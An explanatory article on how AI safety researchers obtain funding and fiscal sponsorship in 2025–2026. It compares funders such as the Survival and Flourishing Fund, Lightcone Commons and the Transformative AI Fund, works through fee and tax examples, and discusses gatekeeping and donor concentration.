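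A bigger budget might not have helped sponsored projects much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated how its evaluators would have spent another $15 million. Recommendations payable to Ashgro, BERI and Rethink Priorities came to $650,000, or about 4% of that sum, compared with 11% of the actual round. (Both percentages include the charities' own teams and collaborations, and the simulation left out some small increases.)

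The fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations in the autumn, and the same rule could be applied to them. Its 2026 terms keep the rule on individuals, so the first premise still holds for this fund.

### Funders that pay individuals

Other funders do pay individuals, but the best known, the Long-Term Future Fund, closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). The average was about $42,000, so direct grants were common but small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended almost as much money in 2025 alone as the Long-Term Future Fund granted in total.

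The LTFF's managers wanted to spend their time on other work, but the legal burden of unusual grants also contributed to the fund's closure. Parikh (2026), in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, writes that grants to individuals, companies and policy projects took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Parikh increasingly avoided grants that would be awkward for that charity. So when a funder pays an individual, the funder has to do the checks that a sponsor would do, and this work can influence which researchers get money.

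EA Funds has replaced its old fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which pays individuals, new organisations, and established organisations with new projects. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. Anyone can apply at any time.

The new fund started with about $1 million, most of it left over from the old fund. At the old fund's average grant of $42,000, that would pay for only about 24 grants, though the new fund is trying to raise much more. Lundin, who leads it, declined to promise a response time at the launch, so a researcher with two months of savings can't count on a quick answer. Lundin expected to publish performance figures before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* treats the fund as new and does not apply the organization's evaluation of the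 old fund to it.

Manifund, the regranting charity, also makes grants to individuals once it judges the work to be charitable. In the summer, grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million round for small projects, with grants between $5,000 and $50,000, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*.

Lightcone Commons may matter more than any of these because it handles more money. Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs the discussion site LessWrong, launched it in 2026 as a platform where several funders consider the same applications. Evaluators rank the projects, each funder decides which evaluators to trust, and funders who like the same project split the cost. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to pay out $15 million to $25 million. The funders included Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Coefficient Giving has long helped distribute, and Jaan Tallinn.

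Lightcone Commons accepts individuals, companies and charities. *Apply for funding* states that the platform provides the fiscal sponsorship itself if an individual's work is charitable. Its nonprofit receives the donation and pays the grant. If the recipient is not a charity and the funder does not need a charitable grant, a separate company can sign the contract and make the payment.

At Lightcone Commons, a researcher can apply without a sponsor and gets one if the application succeeds. This helps newcomers who need a sponsor to get funding but can't get a sponsor until they have a funder. An earlier programme by the same charity also accepted individuals, and used Hack Club Bank, the Hack Foundation's sponsorship service, when a grant needed a sponsor (*Launching Lightspeed Grants*).

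Lightcone Commons normally charges funders a 5% fee on top of each grant. For a $100,000 grant, the funder pays $105,000 and the researcher gets $100,000. At Ashgro, the researcher would have $90,000 to $95,000 left after the fee, but would get a salary and someone to run the payroll. Lightcone Commons offers a grant rather than a job, so its sponsorship looks closer to Model C.

Lightcone Commons is also reasonably fast. Applications for the first round closed on 22 August, Habryka promised recommendations by 22 October, and funders then had two months to pay, so a successful applicant could have waited up to four months after the deadline. The platform had decided the first round's grants by mid-November and plans a new round every three months. It also lets funders appoint people who can make urgent grants immediately.

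Some funding must still go to a charity, but researchers can now sometimes apply before finding one. The strongest reasons to join Ashgro or Rethink Priorities are now the employment and administration they provide, and access to funders that require an existing sponsor.

### Speed, acceptance and location

Using a fiscal sponsor is nearly always faster than setting up a new charity. At a 10% fee, it is also cheaper until the project's income reaches roughly $400,000 to $750,000 a year, or more if running its own charity would be expensive.

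New funding could take some teams past that point immediately. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders of AI safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. A team with that much funding might need a sponsor for its first few months, but it probably wouldn't need one for as long as several years.

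The chance that a sponsor will accept a project is harder to estimate. Rethink Priorities' 195 expressions of interest do not give an acceptance rate, and other sponsors publish even less. But the 2025 recommendations went through 12 charities, several of which do not specialise in sponsorship. A project with funding and a clear charitable purpose can probably find a sponsor, though perhaps not its first choice.

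Money is likely to be the greater difficulty. ACX Grants, a small-grants programme not limited to AI, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42 of them, or 6% (*ACX Grants Results 2025*). The organisers liked some of the other applicants' ideas but could not afford to fund them or did not have time to assess them. A sponsor could have helped those applicants only if it also had money to give.

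A researcher's location can rule out a project even if it has a funder and a sponsor. Lightcone Commons warns that, in its experience, sending money to Russia or India is nearly impossible. In India, a salary through a local employer of record might work where a grant does not, because India regulates foreign charitable contributions separately from ordinary business payments. The sponsor would need local legal advice before promising this. Sanctions and banking restrictions make paying researchers in Russia much harder.

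Researchers who all live in one country could look for a sponsor there, since a local charity already knows how to employ people under local law. Epistea is a Czech association, and Whistleblower Netzwerk is a German one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend grants to charities in most countries. A US sponsor is most useful when the team is spread over several countries or its funders can pay only US charities.

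### What independent researchers lack

A sponsor that meets all these conditions will still help only if administration was the obstacle. BERI's 2022 survey suggests that it sometimes is, but most respondents had university posts, which gave them a salary, colleagues and often a supervisor, all of which an unaffiliated researcher may lack.

The recent evidence on what such people need is mostly indirect and comes from funders, who describe the gaps they have seen and decide what to offer. Lundin thinks AI safety has plenty of fellowships and courses but much less support for starting organisations. Founders weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and some who cannot get money in time begin a PhD or take a secure post that may be less useful. Whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000.

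Lundin was raising money for a fund that makes such grants, so this account is not neutral, but it is plausible. If it is right, the main difficulty arises before a sponsor usually becomes involved. A sponsor can pay a researcher monthly from a one-year grant but cannot promise pay beyond that year. Sponsorship may even make a gap in funding worse if the researcher has to give notice on a flat or has a visa that depends on the job.

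Other funders offer resources that a sponsor normally does not. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered grants, office space and computing to projects at its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, with a deadline at the end of October 2026. It gave priority to people who wanted to be active members in person. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The credits pay for the AI company's own model-training service, so they would not cover a researcher's rent.

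The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians in the San Francisco Bay Area by January 2027 and 30 to 100 for the following September, according to *Open Thread 451*. Its hires would have a salary and colleagues without needing a sponsor of their own, if they could move to California.

| Need | What a sponsor usually does | Who else can help |
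|---|---|---|
| A legal recipient for the grant | Provides it | Lightcone Commons, a university |
| Steady income | Pays a salary until the grant runs out | Funders, with longer grants |
| Employment in another country | Hires through an employer of record or local entity | A charity in that country |
| Computing | Signs the contract and pays the bill | Funders, or companies that give credits |
| Mentoring | Little, unless it also does research | Training programmes, universities |
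| Colleagues | None for a lone researcher | Shared offices, a larger team |

Sponsors differ on the last two rows of the table. Rethink Priorities trains managers, and a research charity such as Convergence may have staff who understand the project, but neither amounts to regular scientific supervision. A researcher working alone in Nairobi may get excellent payroll support and still wait weeks for anyone to read a draft.

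The number of people in this position is also uncertain. Graduates of training programmes such as MATS are among the most likely to need a sponsor, because they leave with a research project and perhaps a grant. But those who join a company, a university or an established charity no longer need one, so the number of graduates is not a reliable measure of demand for sponsorship.

### One person with $30,000

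A researcher with a $30,000 grant should usually take the money directly if the funder allows it. The amount fits the Transformative AI Fund and grantmaking.ai but is well below Convergence's minimum budget.

Suppose the researcher lives in the United States and joins a Model A sponsor that charges 10%. The sponsor keeps $3,000 of the $30,000 grant. The remaining $27,000 has to cover the employer's payroll tax, so the salary is about $25,100, or $23,200 after the employee's payroll tax. If the researcher took the grant directly and owed self-employment tax on all of it, about $25,800 would be left, so the sponsorship costs roughly $2,600. These figures are before income tax.

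The sponsor's fee might be worth paying for someone who needs payslips to rent a flat, or who would otherwise spend several weeks on accounts. It might also be unavoidable if the donor gives from a donor-advised fund. In most other cases, a researcher with this much money will gain more from a mentor or a desk near other researchers than from a sponsor.

### Five people in four countries

A team spread across several countries has the best case for a sponsor. Suppose five researchers have $500,000 for a year and live in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Kenya. If they set up their own charity, it would need a way to employ people in all four countries before anyone could start. A sponsor may already have entities in two of them and a supplier that can employ people in the others.

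The team could instead ask for five direct grants of $100,000. That would avoid the sponsor's fee, but nobody would hold the money for the project as a whole. If one researcher left after three months, the other four would have no right to the unspent part of that person's grant, and hiring a replacement would require another grant application. One researcher would also have to sign the cloud computing contract personally and be liable for the bill.

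The Transformative AI Fund would also be unlikely to pay for the whole project, since its grants rarely exceed $300,000. Lightcone Commons has no such limit and could split the cost between funders, but it does not offer to employ the team.

Administration is an obstacle for these researchers, and they already have one another as colleagues. Before they sign, they still need to check that the sponsor can pay people in each of their countries. If the fifth person lived in India rather than Germany, they should ask the sponsor how it would pay that person and whether it has paid anyone there before.

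### A policy group that wants to lobby

Sponsors already host large policy groups. Three such groups, the AI Policy Institute, the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, account for $2.9 million of the $9.1 million in the 2025 count. A group that mainly publishes research can therefore expect sponsorship to work, and it can do some lobbying within the sponsor's limits.

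A group that exists to pass a bill will probably need another legal entity, usually a 501(c)(4). This is a tax-exempt organisation that can lobby without the limits on charities, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. The Center for AI Safety has both a charity and a 501(c)(4), called the Action Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for the charity in 2025 and $772,000 for the Action Fund.

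If the group wants to spend $600,000, half of it on lobbying, for instance, a sponsor could hold $300,000 for research while the 501(c)(4) raised the other $300,000 from donors who did not need a deduction. Lightcone Commons considers applications from such organisations. The group would have to record how staff divided their time, because it may not spend money given for charitable research on lobbying. It would also have to run the 501(c)(4) itself, including its board, accounts and tax returns, so the sponsor would handle only part of the administration.

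### A team with commercial income

A team that expects most of its income from customers should normally form a company. Ashgro would probably turn it down, and a charity may owe tax on income from a business unrelated to its purposes. The team would also find it hard to take its product with it if it left, as Apollo's purchase of its own intellectual property illustrates.

A company can still get money from some AI safety funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations included $186,000 for Ulyssean PBC and $160,000 for Augur LLC. Under its 2026 rules, a company must already be incorporated and have its own bank account, and the money may come as a grant or an investment. The fund usually considers only companies in four countries, but it may consider companies elsewhere if they accept stricter conditions, such as a commitment to open-source development.

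Sponsorship works better for a team with only a little commercial income. A research group with $450,000 in grants and a $50,000 contract to test a model could ask a sponsor to sign the contract, if the testing serves the same charitable purpose. The team should raise this before it joins, because a sponsor may refuse a contract that does too little to limit the sponsor's liability or that lets the customer keep the results secret.

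If the team hopes to sell software later, it could keep the commercial work in a separate company from the start. The company would have to pay a fair price for any charity property it used. This creates extra work, but it is easier than working out later which code donors paid for.

### Whether sponsors and funders become gatekeepers

A few people could decide who gets to work on AI safety outside a university or company. A researcher has to satisfy a sponsor, an evaluator and a funder, who may know one another because the field is small. If they agree about which research is promising, they could all reject an unusual project for the same reason.

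Projects can choose a general sponsor, which only needs to know that the work is charitable and manageable. In the 2025 recommendations, the Hack Foundation, whose main work is supporting teenagers' coding clubs, and the Players Philanthropy Fund together received a quarter of the sponsored money, though most of that was for the AI Policy Institute. No charity handled more than a fifth of the total, so a researcher whom Ashgro turned down could still apply to several other sponsors.

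General sponsors do little to reduce the concentration of funders. All $9.1 million in the count came from Jaan Tallinn. To be guaranteed a place in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, an applicant must first receive a speculation grant from someone chosen by Tallinn or the fund's advisers. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The evaluators who then review the applications have little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was one of them, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that they could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

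The fund's process protects some unusual projects because it favours work that excites at least one evaluator over work that everybody mildly likes. All of AI Safety Camp's $200,000 came from evaluators in one of the round's three tracks. Evaluators in the other two recommended nothing for the project, so it might have received no money under a majority vote.

Lightcone Commons makes it easier to reach several funders because it has imported applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. No evaluator or funder can block a grant that another funder wants to make. But Lightcone Infrastructure now runs the platform, can sponsor individuals whose applications succeed, hosts other projects and has received money from Tallinn. Its nonprofit can also refuse a particular grant, a power the law requires sponsors to keep. People who need Lightcone's sponsorship therefore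 need its approval, although a funder can still pay them by another route.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Habryka, who founded Lightcone Commons, was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which decided to distribute much of its remaining money through the platform. Lightcone waived its fees on that money. A commenter on Parikh's announcement approved of the waiver but considered fees the smaller concern, since many grants will go to friends and former colleagues of the people who award them.

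Policy work may be more exposed to gatekeeping than technical research. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that a handful of advocacy organisations dominate AI safety policy in Washington and have a strong incentive to protect their position. A new group could get around them by joining a general sponsor, but it would still need donors willing to back a rival approach.

Many of the field's donors also depend on the AI industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) reported that the next large increase in funding depended on AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. A commenter on Chen's questions cited an estimate of a 10% chance that leading AI companies will lose most of their value or revenue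 within two years, and would have guessed higher.

A rise in share prices could bring in many new donors with different priorities, which would weaken the current gatekeepers. A crash could leave researchers at every sponsor looking for money at the same time. A general sponsor would probably survive a crash better than one that hosts only AI safety projects, but its AI safety researchers would still need new grants to keep their jobs.
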